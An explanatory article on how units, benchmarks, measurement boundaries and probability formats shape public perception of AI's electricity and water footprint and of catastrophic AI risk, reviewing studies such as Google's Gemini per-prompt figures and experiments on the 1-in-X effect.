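# Vivid comparisons and public misjudgment of AI's environmental and catastrophic risks

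## How a comparison gives a number meaning

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on servers in data centres, which use electricity and often need water for cooling. Some researchers think future systems could cause disasters as large as human extinction. Few people have a direct sense of such amounts and risks, so journalists, companies and campaigners describe them with comparisons, such as a bottle of water per email, ten Google searches per chatbot question, or a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Researchers who study these comparisons draw on energy accounting, risk analysis and the psychology of numbers. The main difficulty is that accurate statements of the same quantity can leave very different impressions of its size.

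Take an invented chatbot service that needs 0.5 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, on average, to answer a request, and that answers a billion requests a day. A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy. A watt-hour is a unit of energy, which the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* defines as one watt used for one hour, so a 40-watt bulb burning for five hours uses 200 Wh. The rest is arithmetic:

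| Statement | How to reach it |
|---|---|
| 1,800 joules per request | 1 Wh is 3,600 joules |
| 0.0005 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per request | 1 kWh is 1,000 Wh |
| 18 seconds of a 100-watt television per request | 0.5 Wh ÷ 100 W = 0.005 hours |
| 500 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day | 0.5 Wh × 1 billion requests |
| About 21 megawatts (MW) of constant power | 500 MWh ÷ 24 hours |

Someone who wants the service to look wasteful will quote the joules or the daily total, while someone defending it will prefer the kilowatt-hours or the comparison with a television, and both can do so without lying.

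Real services are close to this. In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates of the energy used to run AI models, Bahi (2026) gives 0.34 Wh for a short chatbot answer and calculates that a billion such answers a day would draw about 14 MW. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) uses 0.3 Wh per query and gives a total of 750 MWh a day, which implies 2.5 billion daily queries.

### Five choices

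The writer of a comparison chooses a unit, a benchmark (the familiar thing the figure is compared with), a boundary (what the figure counts), a time period, and whether to give a per-use figure or a total. Writers often make some of these choices without noticing.

Changing the unit changes the numeral but not the quantity. For example, 1,800 joules is the same amount of energy as 0.0005 kWh, although the first numeral is 3.6 million times larger.

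The same number can seem large or small depending on the benchmark. Newspapers widely repeated that a message to ChatGPT takes ten times the electricity of a Google search, which makes the message seem wasteful. Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, compared an estimate of 0.0029 kWh per message with an electric oven, which uses 4 kWh in an hour. Roasting a tray of potatoes for an hour then takes as much electricity as 1,379 messages, which makes a single message seem negligible. Later estimates of the energy per message are about ten times lower, but they don't change the point about benchmarks.

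A measurement's boundary, meaning what it counts, is harder to see because the sentence rarely states it. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two figures for the energy used by the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant, 0.10 Wh and 0.24 Wh. The lower figure counts only the specialised AI chips while they work, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. The higher one covers the whole fleet and adds the surrounding processors and memory, the machines kept idle in case demand surges, and the building's cooling and power conversion. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, which announced the results, Vahdat and Dean (2025) called the lower figure "an optimistic scenario at best". Bahi attributes most of the disagreement between published figures to differences in what a study counts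 and in the task it measures, and finds that five independent estimates for ordinary chatbot answers agree within a factor of 1.8 once those match.

Changing the time period in a comparison can make the benchmark larger or smaller without changing the quantity. The language-model work analysed in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) consumed an estimated 15,887 cubic metres of water, which the paper equates to 140 years of one average American's use. The same volume would supply 140 average Americans for one year, or about 51,000 for one day.

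Multiplying the energy of one typical use by the number of uses often gives the wrong total. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities. The most energy-hungry tenth of requests accounted for about 60% of the electricity, so the typical (median) request used much less than the average. Many visible prompts also triggered further, hidden calls to the model. An institution that multiplied a typical figure by its count of visible prompts would therefore underestimate its electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 at present, and about 15 in a scenario of heavy use in 2030. As an example of the mistake, Garland and Heneghan cite a Washington Post article that equated a median query with one second of microwave time and a hundred questions with heating one burrito, although a hundred questions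 need a hundred times the mean. These results are modelled and depend on assumptions about who sends what, but the statistical point holds for any skewed distribution. The problem does not affect the invented service, but only because its 0.5 Wh is defined as an average.

Estimating the water used by one prompt from a national total can also mislead. As Silicon Canals points out, national figures for data-centre water cover video streaming, storage and business software as well as AI, so dividing them by a guessed number of prompts gives a number that looks precise but has little basis.

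### Two meanings of water use

Water figures need more care than electricity figures, because water "use" can mean either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is water taken from a river, an aquifer or a public supply. The USGS's *Water use terminology* defines consumption as the part of that water that evaporates, passes through plants, ends up in products or crops, or otherwise becomes unavailable for immediate use.

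The gap between withdrawal and consumption depends on where the water is used. Google's data centres consume about 80% of what they withdraw, according to Elsworth and colleagues, so the two figures differ only modestly for on-site cooling. Power plants return most of their cooling water. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites American averages of 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed for each kilowatt-hour generated. At those rates, generating electricity for the invented service would withdraw about 22 million litres a day and consume about 1.6 million, and a headline writer could call either figure the service's water use.

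Li and colleagues also separate three places where AI uses water: on site, to cool the data centre; off site, at the power plants that supply it; and in the supply chain, where factories make the chips. For the first two they give a formula, which in simplified form is

water = server energy × (on-site rate + overhead × off-site rate)

Both rates are in litres per kilowatt-hour. The overhead is the building's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses.

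*Scout* (2026), a game that teaches programmers about the resources AI uses, gives an example in which the servers use 0.5 Wh, overhead multiplies this by 1.2, and power plants use 0.4 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The power plants use 0.24 millilitres (mL) in every version of the example. On-site cooling adds 0.10 mL in one version and 0.50 mL in another, for totals of 0.34 and 0.74 mL. These values are invented, but real sites also differ in how much water they use for cooling. The data centre in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* evaporates no cooling water, and its entire water footprint is at power plants. An operator could truthfully say that such a site uses zero water for cooling, and readers could easily take this to mean that it uses no water at all.

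### The comparison as a ratio

Every comparison of size is a ratio:

R = A ÷ B

where A is the quantity in question and B the benchmark. "Eighteen seconds of television" puts 0.5 Wh over the energy a television uses in a second. For the total, 21 MW over 100 watts gives about 208,000 televisions running without a break.

R is meaningful only if A and B count the same things over the same period. Comparing a year of the invented service with a day of those televisions makes R 365 times what it would be over equal periods. If A's boundary includes only a fraction *a* of its full footprint and B's a fraction *b*, the published ratio equals the true one multiplied by *a*/*b*. The international standards body ISO (2006) requires comparative life-cycle studies to use the same functional unit (the service delivered, such as one answer) and equivalent system boundaries, and to identify any differences.

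A well-known comparison of water figures breaks that rule. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.26 mL per median prompt, about five drops, and describe this as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL. Their figure covers only on-site water. *Expert Assessment* (2025) notes that the 45 mL estimate, from the French company Mistral, also includes indirect water. Shaolei Ren, who wrote the 2023 water paper with Li and Yang, objected that Google was "hiding the critical information", as quoted in PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information*.

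At the American average of 3.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, generating the electricity for Google's median prompt adds about 0.74 mL, for a total near 1 mL. Mistral's figure is then about 45 times Google's, down from 173 times using the published numbers. Ren was therefore right about the boundary, but a large gap remains, presumably because of differences in the models, the length of the answers and the accounting methods.

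Even when both sides of a comparison use the same boundary, the writer still has to choose which boundary to use. In the *Scout* example, on-site water differs fivefold between the two settings, while total water, on-site plus off-site, differs by a factor of 2.2. Both ratios are fair, but a town worried about its own reservoir needs the first, and someone adding up the whole footprint needs the second.

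### Probability and severity

Comparisons of risk have the same structure, but they can involve severity as well as probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists several technical meanings of the word, two of them numerical: the probability of an unwanted event, and that probability multiplied by a measure of the event's severity, usually deaths. In a population of eight billion, a 1% chance of an event that kills a tenth of people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills everybody both come to eight million expected deaths. Many people would not call those risks equal, since only the second event ends the species, and several philosophers have criticised the technical definitions as too narrow. A benchmark can therefore have the same probability as an AI risk but a very different severity.

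Writers can state a probability as a percentage (5%), as a frequency (5 in 100) or in the form 1 in X (1 in 20). Readers also need to know who or what the probability applies to, and over what period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design medical decision aids, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%". For rare disasters, the period can change the number a great deal. A 10% chance over a century, spread evenly, is about 1 in 950 each year. A 10% chance of a crash on one flight is the same percentage, but over a period many thousands of times shorter.

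In a survey, the display format is the form in which people see a probability. The response format is the form in which they must state their own, for instance by typing a percentage or filling in the X of "1 in X". Researchers can change one without changing the other, and an effect of one doesn't prove an effect of the other.

### Three ways to fail

Some comparisons fail because the number is wrong. Writing 0.5 kWh instead of 0.5 Wh for the invented request, for example, overstates its energy use a thousandfold. People also repeat estimates without their conditions. Silicon Canals describes how a modelled range of water use for one older system, in stated places and under stated assumptions, became a fixed amount for every chatbot request. Secrecy makes such errors harder to correct. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) argues that missing company data leads to misconceptions, including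 overestimates, and that the resulting bad press makes developers even less willing to disclose data.

An accurate number can also mislead when it is compared with a mismatched benchmark. Google's five drops of water and Mistral's 45 mL can both be correct within their own measurement boundaries, but comparing them is misleading because those boundaries differ.

Readers can also misjudge a fair comparison. In the experiments in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, the same probability seemed higher to people when written as "1 in x" than as a percentage. Google's other comparison, that a median prompt takes less energy than nine seconds of television, may have the opposite effect and make AI's energy use seem smaller. The arithmetic is correct, since a 100-watt set uses 0.24 Wh in 8.6 seconds. The Decoder objected that almost nobody sends just one request, and that the comparison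 draws attention away from the billions of prompts a day. Checking the arithmetic can reveal a false number, and checking definitions can reveal a mismatched benchmark, but only an experiment can show whether readers conclude that the whole service uses little energy because one prompt does.

### What counts as a misperception

For energy and water, misperception can be defined fairly clearly as a belief that differs from a measurable value. But companies hold the measurements, and researchers may judge the public against unreliable figures. In *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people, mostly academics, developers and students, and reported that 88.3% misestimated chatbot energy use. They put a ChatGPT query at 0.30 to 0.40 Wh and a Google search at about 0.04 Wh, a ratio of roughly 7.5 to 10. When asked how the two compare, 37 respondents said a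 query uses five times as much energy, 25 said ten times and two said the energy was equal. But Google's own figure for a search, published in 2009 and cited by Bahi, was 0.3 Wh, which would make the two who answered "equal" the accurate ones. A twofold error may therefore reflect only the researcher's choice of source, though a hundredfold error would be a misperception whichever source was used.

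Nobody can measure the probability that AI will cause human extinction, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and well-informed people disagree widely about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "risk perception" is, strictly speaking, a misleading term for any risk, because researchers who use it are measuring attitudes and expectations. Anyone who calls the public's estimate of AI extinction risk too high or too low is therefore comparing it with someone else's estimate. Two narrower criticisms don't depend on the true probability. People can be wrong about what experts believe, which a survey of experts can check. They can also be inconsistent. If the public answers 2% to one version of a question and 1 in 30 million to another, the answers differ by a factor of 600,000, and at least one of them is a poor record of what people think.

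## Experiments on units, large numbers and ways of stating odds

To test how the wording of a quantity affects people's answers, psychologists divide them at random into groups and show each group the same amount in a different form. Because the groups are otherwise alike, a difference too large for chance must come from the form. Hardly any of these experiments concern AI. They use questions about warranties, public budgets and diseases, and some of their results have held up much better than others.

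### Units

Suppose one dishwasher has a seven-year warranty and another a nine-year warranty. The second warranty is 29% longer in any unit, but the gap is 2 in years and 24 in months (84 versus 108). Pandelaere, Briers and Lembregts (2011), in *How to make a 29% increase look bigger*, found that such gaps look larger in the smaller unit (the unit effect), and that stating quality in that unit makes people more likely to choose the better product.

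The effect also appeared in a real choice between snacks. *Pay attention! Many consumers believe 36 months is longer than 3 years* (2011), a press summary of the research, describes how people leaving the laboratory could take either a free apple or a Twix bar. Some saw the energy content in kilocalories (59 for the apple and 246 for the Twix), and others saw it in kilojoules (247 and 1,029). More people took the apple when the figures were in kilojoules, which made the difference 782 instead of 187.

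Pandelaere and colleagues attribute this to people focusing on the number and forgetting that the label could have used another unit. The effect disappeared when the experimenters reminded people of the alternatives, which suggests that people can convert months into years but don't think to. A writer could presumably give the same reminder by printing both units, for example "0.5 Wh (1,800 joules)".

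*Is bigger always better?* (Cadario, Parguel and Benoit-Moreau, 2016) replicated the effect with the carbon emissions figures in car advertisements, which are closer to what people read about AI. It also found that highly numerate people may be more prone to the effect, perhaps because they take more notice of numbers. One replication is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that educated readers are immune.

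The unit effect concerns the gap between two options, but a news story about AI often gives a single figure, in a unit such as the watt-hour that many readers hardly know. Shen and Urminsky (2013), in *Making Sense of Nonsense*, studied that situation in five experiments. In one, 84 American students could bid their own money for an amount of foreign currency labelled only "X". Some saw X0.69, which was in British pounds, and others saw X6.83, which was in Chinese yuan. Each amount was worth exactly one dollar. When the X was in smaller type than the number, the average bids were $0.93 for X0.69 and $5.39 for X6.83. When the X was in larger type, they were $1.98 and $3.32, a gap that could be due to chance.

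The same thing happened with an invented unit of length, the "zq". Each of 104 graduate students drew the length of a matchstick measuring either 3 zq or 12 zq. With the number in black and the unit in grey, the lines averaged 4.1 cm and 8.8 cm. With the colours swapped, they averaged 5.1 cm and 5.6 cm.

A larger experiment, in which 764 adults saw the price of a hotel room in Rio de Janeiro, helped to show why this happens. The size of the currency symbol affected responses to prices in Brazilian reals but not in dollars. The effect also disappeared when people were first asked how well they knew units such as the cubit and the bushel. Afterwards, 94% could pick out the exact price and unit from a list, so they had read the unit without thinking about what it meant.

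However, noticing an unfamiliar unit made people treat large and small numbers alike without making them better informed. Treating them alike was correct for the foreign money, since both amounts were worth a dollar, but one hotel room cost two and a half times as much as the other in any currency. Emphasising "joules" might therefore stop readers from being alarmed by the number 1,800, but they would still need a benchmark to judge whether 1,800 joules is a lot.

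### Millions, billions and trillions

People have trouble telling very large totals apart. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments on government spending, with about 400 people in each.

In the first experiment, in March 2020, participants rated from 0 to 100 how well a COVID-19 relief package would deal with the economic damage. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, and others about payments to individual taxpayers of either $1,200 or $24,000. In both cases the larger sum was 20 times the smaller. Raising the individual payment lifted the average rating by about 36 points, while raising the national package lifted it by only about 10.

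Earlier theories had proposed that people sense numbers on a logarithmic scale, on which equal ratios feel equal. On such a scale the two increases should have felt the same, because

log(24,000) − log(1,200) = log(2 trillion) − log(100 billion) = log 20

Since they didn't, Boyce-Jacino and colleagues conclude that the mental scale flattens even faster than a logarithm as numbers grow. That conclusion seems too strong for this experiment alone. As they acknowledge, a national package pays for much more than cheques to individuals, so the two sets of ratings weren't answers to quite the same question. The printed numeral also fell from 100 to 2 as the national package grew from billions to trillions, and the unit effect suggests many readers attend to the numeral.

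The other experiments are more convincing because they had a clear measure of success. Participants learned the costs of eight government programmes, then ranked them from memory and were paid for accuracy. Eight programmes make 28 pairs, so guessing would put about 14 in the right order. People who saw national totals got 17.9 right, and people who saw the cost per head ($10 for a $3 billion programme) got 19.2. In another experiment, participants chose which of two programmes to fund, often with only the price to distinguish them. They picked the cheaper one 63% of the time with national totals and 69% with costs per head.

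Costs per person are both familiar and small, and either property could have helped. To separate the two, the researchers invented an unfamiliar unit called the "capitol dome", equal to $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. Participants who saw costs in domes ranked 19.9 pairs correctly, compared with 18.3 for those who saw dollars. Part of the benefit of perspective sentences, which restate an unfamiliar number using a ratio, rank or change of unit, may therefore come from the smaller number rather than the familiar object.

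These gains are modest, at five or six percentage points, and they concern whether people can tell amounts apart, not whether people think any one amount is large. Dividing a data centre's electricity use by its number of users could help readers compare it with another data centre and still leave them thinking that both use a trivial amount.

Magnitude neglect and the unit effect work in opposite directions, probably because they involve different ranges of numbers. Months produce bigger numbers than years and make a gap look wider, whereas national totals produce bigger numbers than costs per head and make a gap harder to see. Most people have a feeling for an extra 24 months but not for an extra 1,900 billion dollars. If so, a writer can exaggerate a difference by moving from single digits to hundreds and obscure it by moving from hundreds to billions, but these experiments don't show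 where one effect gives way to the other.

### Death tolls and fear

People can also understand that one number is larger than another without feeling any different about it. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, asked people to imagine a disaster that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and to rate their fear from 0 to 10. Each person saw only one death toll. Among 83 Spanish students who read about an unknown disease, fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000 than for 100. The pattern was the same for a leak of poisonous fumes and an earthquake.

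The fumes and earthquake experiments had only 30 people each, or about ten per death toll, so a real increase in fear between 100 and 1,000 deaths could easily have gone undetected. A later experiment with 138 students is better evidence. Fear of 1,000 deaths was 0.3 points lower than fear of 100, with a standard error of about 0.3, so a substantial increase is unlikely.

That experiment and another with 254 German internet users also found that fear of deaths had not levelled off simply because people were insensitive to the numbers. Participants rated the bare number 1,000 as much larger than 100, and they expected to be more upset by losing 1,000 euros than by losing 100.

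Galesic and Garcia-Retamero argue that people most dread a disaster large enough to wipe out everyone they know. In two further experiments, they asked how many deaths it would take to produce each of five levels of fear, and the median answer for the highest level was 100. In one of these experiments, the median social circle was 77 people. As the theory predicts, participants with smaller circles than that gave lower numbers for the highest level (a median of 40, against 150 for everyone else). But across individuals, the correlation between circle size and number of deaths was only 0.11, which could be chance, so there is better evidence that fear levels off than that social circle size explains why.

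No participant rated a death toll above 1,000, so these experiments didn't test whether "ten million deaths" and "a billion deaths" frighten people about equally, though it is reasonable to suspect that they do. Human extinction may affect people differently, since it would certainly kill everyone in a reader's social circle.

### Ratio bias and the 1-in-X effect

Research on ratio bias suggests that 10 in 100 sounds more likely than 1 in 10, but research on the 1-in-X effect suggests the opposite.

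Ratio bias is the older finding. Kirkpatrick and Epstein reported in 1992 that people preferred a lottery with a 10-in-100 chance of winning to one with a 1-in-10 chance, apparently because they paid more attention to the ten winning chances than to the hundred total. Yamagishi's 1997 paper, *When a 12.86% mortality is more dangerous than 24.14%*, reported a more striking example. Volunteers judged the danger of various causes of death in two sessions a week apart, one using a small denominator and the other a large one. Their judgments followed the numerators, so 1,286 deaths out of 10,000 people (12.86%) seemed more dangerous than about 24 out of 100 (24.14%).

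Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, pointed out that Yamagishi had stated the denominator only once, at the start of each session, which made it easy to neglect. They also thought it artificial to show people two versions of one probability, since a doctor normally gives a patient only one. In their experiments, each participant saw only one version and rated the probability on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high".

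| Risk | Participants | Two ways of stating it | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria on a trip to Kenya | 63 maternity patients | 1 in 200 / 5 in 1,000 | 3.8 / 3.1 (out of 7) |
| Hepatitis A on the same trip | 80 adults | 1 in 200 / 5 in 1,000 | 3.9 / 2.9 (out of 7) |
| Down syndrome in a pregnancy | 100 adults | 1 in 12 / 10 in 120 | 7.5 / 6.2 (out of 11) |
| Down syndrome in a pregnancy | 66 adults | 3 in 48 / 10 in 160 | 3.9 / 3.7 (out of 7) |
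| Domestic violence in Peru | 87 adults | 2 in 5 / 40 in 100 | 5.0 / 4.9 (out of 7) |

Every version with a numerator of 1 received clearly higher ratings than its equivalent. The maternity patients also said that 1 in 200 would worry them more, although they rated malaria itself as equally severe. The ratings barely differed when neither version had a numerator of 1. This suggests that the "1", rather than the smaller denominator, raised the ratings, though samples of 66 and 87 could miss a modest effect.

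Pighin and colleagues then looked for a remedy. Telling 81 patients to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar of white ones didn't help, but showing people a picture did. In an experiment with 192 adults, those who saw only the numbers rated 1 in 10 at 7.4 and 10 in 100 at 5.6. Those who also saw a grid of figures with the affected people marked gave ratings of 5.9 and 6.0. The picture mainly lowered the rating for 1 in 10, so that wording is probably the misleading one. The evidence is weak, however, because the picture's effect on the gap between the two ratings was significant only in a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass than a two-tailed one.

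Fifty-six hospital doctors gave both versions the same average rating. The margin of error was 0.7 points either way, as large as the effect among the maternity patients, so this result doesn't show that doctors are unaffected by the choice of version.

The two effects can coexist because they tend to arise in different situations. According to *"1-in-X" bias* (Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon, 2018), ratio bias typically appears when people compare two ratios, and the 1-in-X effect when they judge the size of a single ratio. People shown both 1 in 10 and 10 in 100 can see that ten is more than one. If they see only "1 in 10", they can't make that comparison, and may find it easy to imagine being the one. This is only a suggested explanation, and researchers haven't settled why the 1-in-X effect occurs. Yamagishi's volunteers fit the pattern less neatly because they judged ratios one at a time,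 but the missing denominator left them with little except numerators to compare.

Advice to writers can conflict for the same reason. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* (2023) repeats a 2007 review's conclusion that 1 in 10 seems less likely than the same ratio written with larger numbers. The 1-in-X effect predicts the opposite for someone reading a news story about a single risk.

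### Four formats compared

One of the surveys in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* compared four display formats. The 2,500 participants matched the UK population in age and sex. Each person saw five risks, from 0.1% to 20%, all in the same format. They imagined that each was an estimate of their own risk of dying if they caught the virus, and rated it on an unnumbered slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

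People rated the risks of 1% and above about 10 points higher when they were written as "x in 100" than as percentages, about 13 points higher as "x in 1,000", and about 30 points higher as "1 in x". A 5% risk therefore seemed much greater to people who read "1 in 20" than to people who read "5%" or "5 in 100".

Ratings tended to rise from percentages to "x in 100" to "x in 1,000", as ratio bias predicts, but ratings for the 1-in-X format were still much higher than for any of these. People in the "x in 1,000" group saw the same denominator five times and probably stopped paying attention to it, much like Yamagishi's volunteers.

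The researchers worried that people who saw a percentage might measure it out along the slider, putting 5% a twentieth of the way along. They gave another group percentages with an 11-point scale instead of the slider. The answers differed significantly only for the 20% risk, so the slider explains little of the gap.

Knowing whose risk it was affected participants' ratings far more than the format did. In another of the surveys, with 700 people, "x in 1,000" seemed higher than the equivalent percentage when the number stood alone. Once participants also read a description of the person at risk, the overall difference between the formats was no longer significant. They rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old with heart disease and diabetes above a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old. Similarly, readers' ideas about what AI is like may affect how they judge a number about it more than the choice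 between 5% and 1 in 20.

Changing the response format had the reverse effect. When participants estimated the risks of five described people, their estimates were highest as percentages, lower out of 100 and lowest out of 1,000. This is consistent with the display results, because if 50 in 1,000 feels like more than 5%, people need a smaller fraction out of 1,000 to express the same sense of danger. Nobody in this experiment had to answer in the form 1 in X.

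### Changes over time

News stories often compare a rate at two dates to show that it has risen. Dickson, Espa and colleagues (2024), in *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, surveyed residents of Trento in Italy. Some read that immigrants had gone from 2.5% of the resident population in 2001 to 6.6% in 2011, and others that they had gone from 1 per 40 inhabitants to 1 per 15. Among the 534 people who gave an opinion, 54.1% of those who saw percentages called the increase high or very high, compared with 76.5% of those who saw the 1-in-X version. Numeracy, scientific knowledge and attitudes to immigration did not significantly change the effect.

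Part of the explanation may be another form of the unit effect, since the denominator changes by 25, from 40 to 15, while the percentage changes by only 4.1 percentage points. Dickson and colleagues also consider an emotional explanation, that a single person is easier to picture than a percentage, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

The gap of 22 percentage points is probably an overestimate. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they chose to separate "high" and "very high" from the other answers because that division gave the largest effect. On the full five-point scale, the difference was still moderate, at 0.46 standard deviations.

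### Effect sizes, failed replications and rare risks

Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014), in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, tried to replicate the 1-in-X effect five times, and three attempts found no significant difference. When they pooled their results with the original ones, making 11 comparisons and 1,131 people, Hedges' *g* was 0.42. Hedges' *g* is one version of the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers (the standard deviation), which lets researchers combine studies that use different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.42 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the 1-in-X version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the other version about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

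The size of the effect also depends on how people answer. In the 2018 experiments by Sirota and colleagues, which had 975 participants, *g* was 0.63 on a scale with verbal labels but only 0.19 on numerical scales, and only one of the four numerical experiments was significant by itself. The numerical answers let the researchers measure accuracy. People overestimated the stated risk by an average of 6.0 percentage points with the 1-in-X version and 3.5 points with the equivalent version, so the 1-in-X version made an existing error worse.

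Effects on decisions are smaller and less certain. *Ratio format shapes health decisions* (Sirota and Juanchich, 2019) reports three experiments in which 1,912 British adults made imaginary medical and travel choices. In one, 39.3% would cancel a trip to Kenya if the risk of malaria was 1 in 13, compared with 30.8% if it was 10 in 130. In another, 53.0% would refuse a steroid if the risk of mental side effects was 1 in 20, compared with 41.2% if it was 5 in 100. The third experiment repeated the steroid question with 702 people who roughly matched the UK population, and the difference nearly disappeared, with 57.6% refusing at 1 in 20 and 56.6% at 10 in 200. The pooled effect on perceived probability was 0.36, in line with the earlier estimate. But the effect on decisions was weakest in the sample closest to the general public, which is a reason to be cautious about predicting how a national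 audience would behave.

The broadest assessment comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a series of systematic reviews of how to present health numbers. According to *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary on the findings, the reviewers included studies that compared at least two formats, enrolled adults without medical training and measured outcomes numerically. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) conclude in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that the 1-in-X format affects how likely a risk seems and how people feel about it. They find far stronger evidence for effects on perceptions than on health behaviour or intentions.

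Comparisons between probabilities are less well understood. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) rate most of the evidence as weak or insufficient because too few studies are similar enough to combine. But they find strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates with a shared denominator, such as 1,000, than from 1-in-X figures. For example, a rise from 4 to 5 in 1,000 is easier to work out than the same rise written as 1 in 250 to 1 in 200.

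Almost all of this research used risks much larger than those quoted for rare disasters. The 2018 experiments used risks from 1.2% to 33%, and the lowest risk in Pighin and colleagues' work was 1 in 200. The COVID-19 comparison of four formats went no lower than 1 in 1,000, a thousand times greater than one in a million. Another experiment in the same survey went down to 1 in 10,000, but it tested visual scales, positive and negative wording and points of comparison instead of these formats. Answer scales can also be too coarse for very small risks. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), two of the imaginary medicines had side-effect risks of 0.1% and 0.01%, but participants could answer only in whole percentages, so nobody could give the correct answer. Pictures are also hard to use for such small risks, because a grid showing one person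 in a million needs a million figures.

The existing results also give conflicting evidence about how format would affect judgments of a one-in-a-million risk. In the COVID-19 survey, format mattered least for the 0.1% risk, perhaps because people in every group placed it near the bottom of the slider. But Dickson and colleagues' explanation implies that the 1-in-X effect should be strongest for changes in small probabilities, where the denominator changes most. For example, a fall from one in a million to one in two million adds a million to the denominator but lowers the risk by only 0.00005 percentage points.

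## Experiments on everyday equivalents, including for AI use

Dividing government budgets by an invented unit helped people rank them, so a smaller number can help even when its unit means nothing to the reader. An everyday equivalent, such as "about the size of Texas", should help more, because it gives readers a benchmark they already know. Researchers have tested such equivalents by measuring how accurately people handle numbers afterwards. But experiments that show people the footprint of their own AI use have mostly measured how they feel about it and whether they change their behavior.

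### Recall, estimation and error detection

Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, had online workers write sentences that put numbers from news articles in perspective. They then ran three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people to test whether people could recall a figure they had read, estimate one they hadn't, and notice one that had been altered. Perspective sentences improved all three. Hullman, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-Expression Strategies*, put the gains in recall and estimation at roughly 10 to 15%.

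Error detection may matter most for AI's footprint, where it is easy to confuse watt-hours with kilowatt-hours. A reader who may have no reason to doubt that a prompt uses 0.3 kWh might doubt it after reading that this would run a 100-watt television for three hours. The experiments used numbers from general news, however, so applying their results to AI is an extrapolation.

*To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) reports experiments with more than 1,000 people in which perspective sentences still improved comprehension six weeks later. The sentences compared the areas and populations of countries with those of US states, according to a later review in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023). Riederer and colleagues first tested how well people knew the states, then built a statistical model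 to choose the best state for each number.

A US state is a nearly ideal benchmark for Americans because they have seen it on maps since childhood and rarely need to update their idea of its size. Few people have similar experience with electricity, so people may forget a comparison involving kilowatt-hours sooner.

### Choosing the object

Hullman and colleagues wrote software that finds familiar objects to explain weights, heights, lengths and volumes. It can match a measurement to a similar object (28 pounds is about the weight of a microwave) or use an object as the unit (3 feet is twice the height of a single bed). It can also compare two unfamiliar objects using two familiar ones in the same proportion, such as a sugar bowl and a watering can for Mercury and Earth.

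The paper sets out criteria for these objects. They should be concrete, countable and rigid. Readers should know both the object and the relevant measurement of it, and that measurement shouldn't vary much between examples. It should also be close to the number it explains. For a length of 55 inches, a 40-inch park bench is better than 46 crayons, because lining up 46 crayons in one's head takes effort. (The crayon figure also looks wrong. Dividing 55 inches by 46 gives a crayon 1.2 inches long, about a third of the length of a new one.)

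Readers rated articles with everyday equivalents about 2 points more helpful on a seven-point scale. In a separate test, people who saw objects of similar size made estimates that were 8% more accurate (±1.6 percentage points). The gain in perceived helpfulness was large but the gain in accuracy was modest, so the equivalents may help readers less than readers think.

Light bulbs, a common benchmark for AI's energy use, do badly on these criteria. Klesel and Messer (2026) point out in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* that an old incandescent bulb needs about 75 watts to give the same light as an 11-watt LED. The 0.24 Wh that Elsworth and colleagues measured for Google's median prompt would run the incandescent bulb for about 12 seconds and the LED for about 79. Most people also know what a light bulb is without knowing how much electricity it uses. A cup of water is a better benchmark on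 both counts.

No single method of choosing benchmarks seems to be best. Cao and colleagues compared three ways of restating dollar amounts in American news stories. The first divided the amount by the US population, the second used objects that online workers had proposed and rated, and the third searched more than ten thousand items from Wikipedia for one that suited the story. For $100 million, the first method gives about 30 cents per person and the second gives the price of a high-end private jet, whatever the story is about. The third gave 0.01% of the military budget for a story about defence cuts and 4% of all baseball salaries for one about the Cincinnati Reds.

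Participants acted as editors trying to make articles easier to read. On average, they liked the per-person figures about as much as the ones tailored to the story, and preferred both to the online workers' objects. A combination of all three methods did better than any single method, because people's preferences differed and the best choice varied from story to story. The study measured what people thought would help readers, which may not be what does help them.

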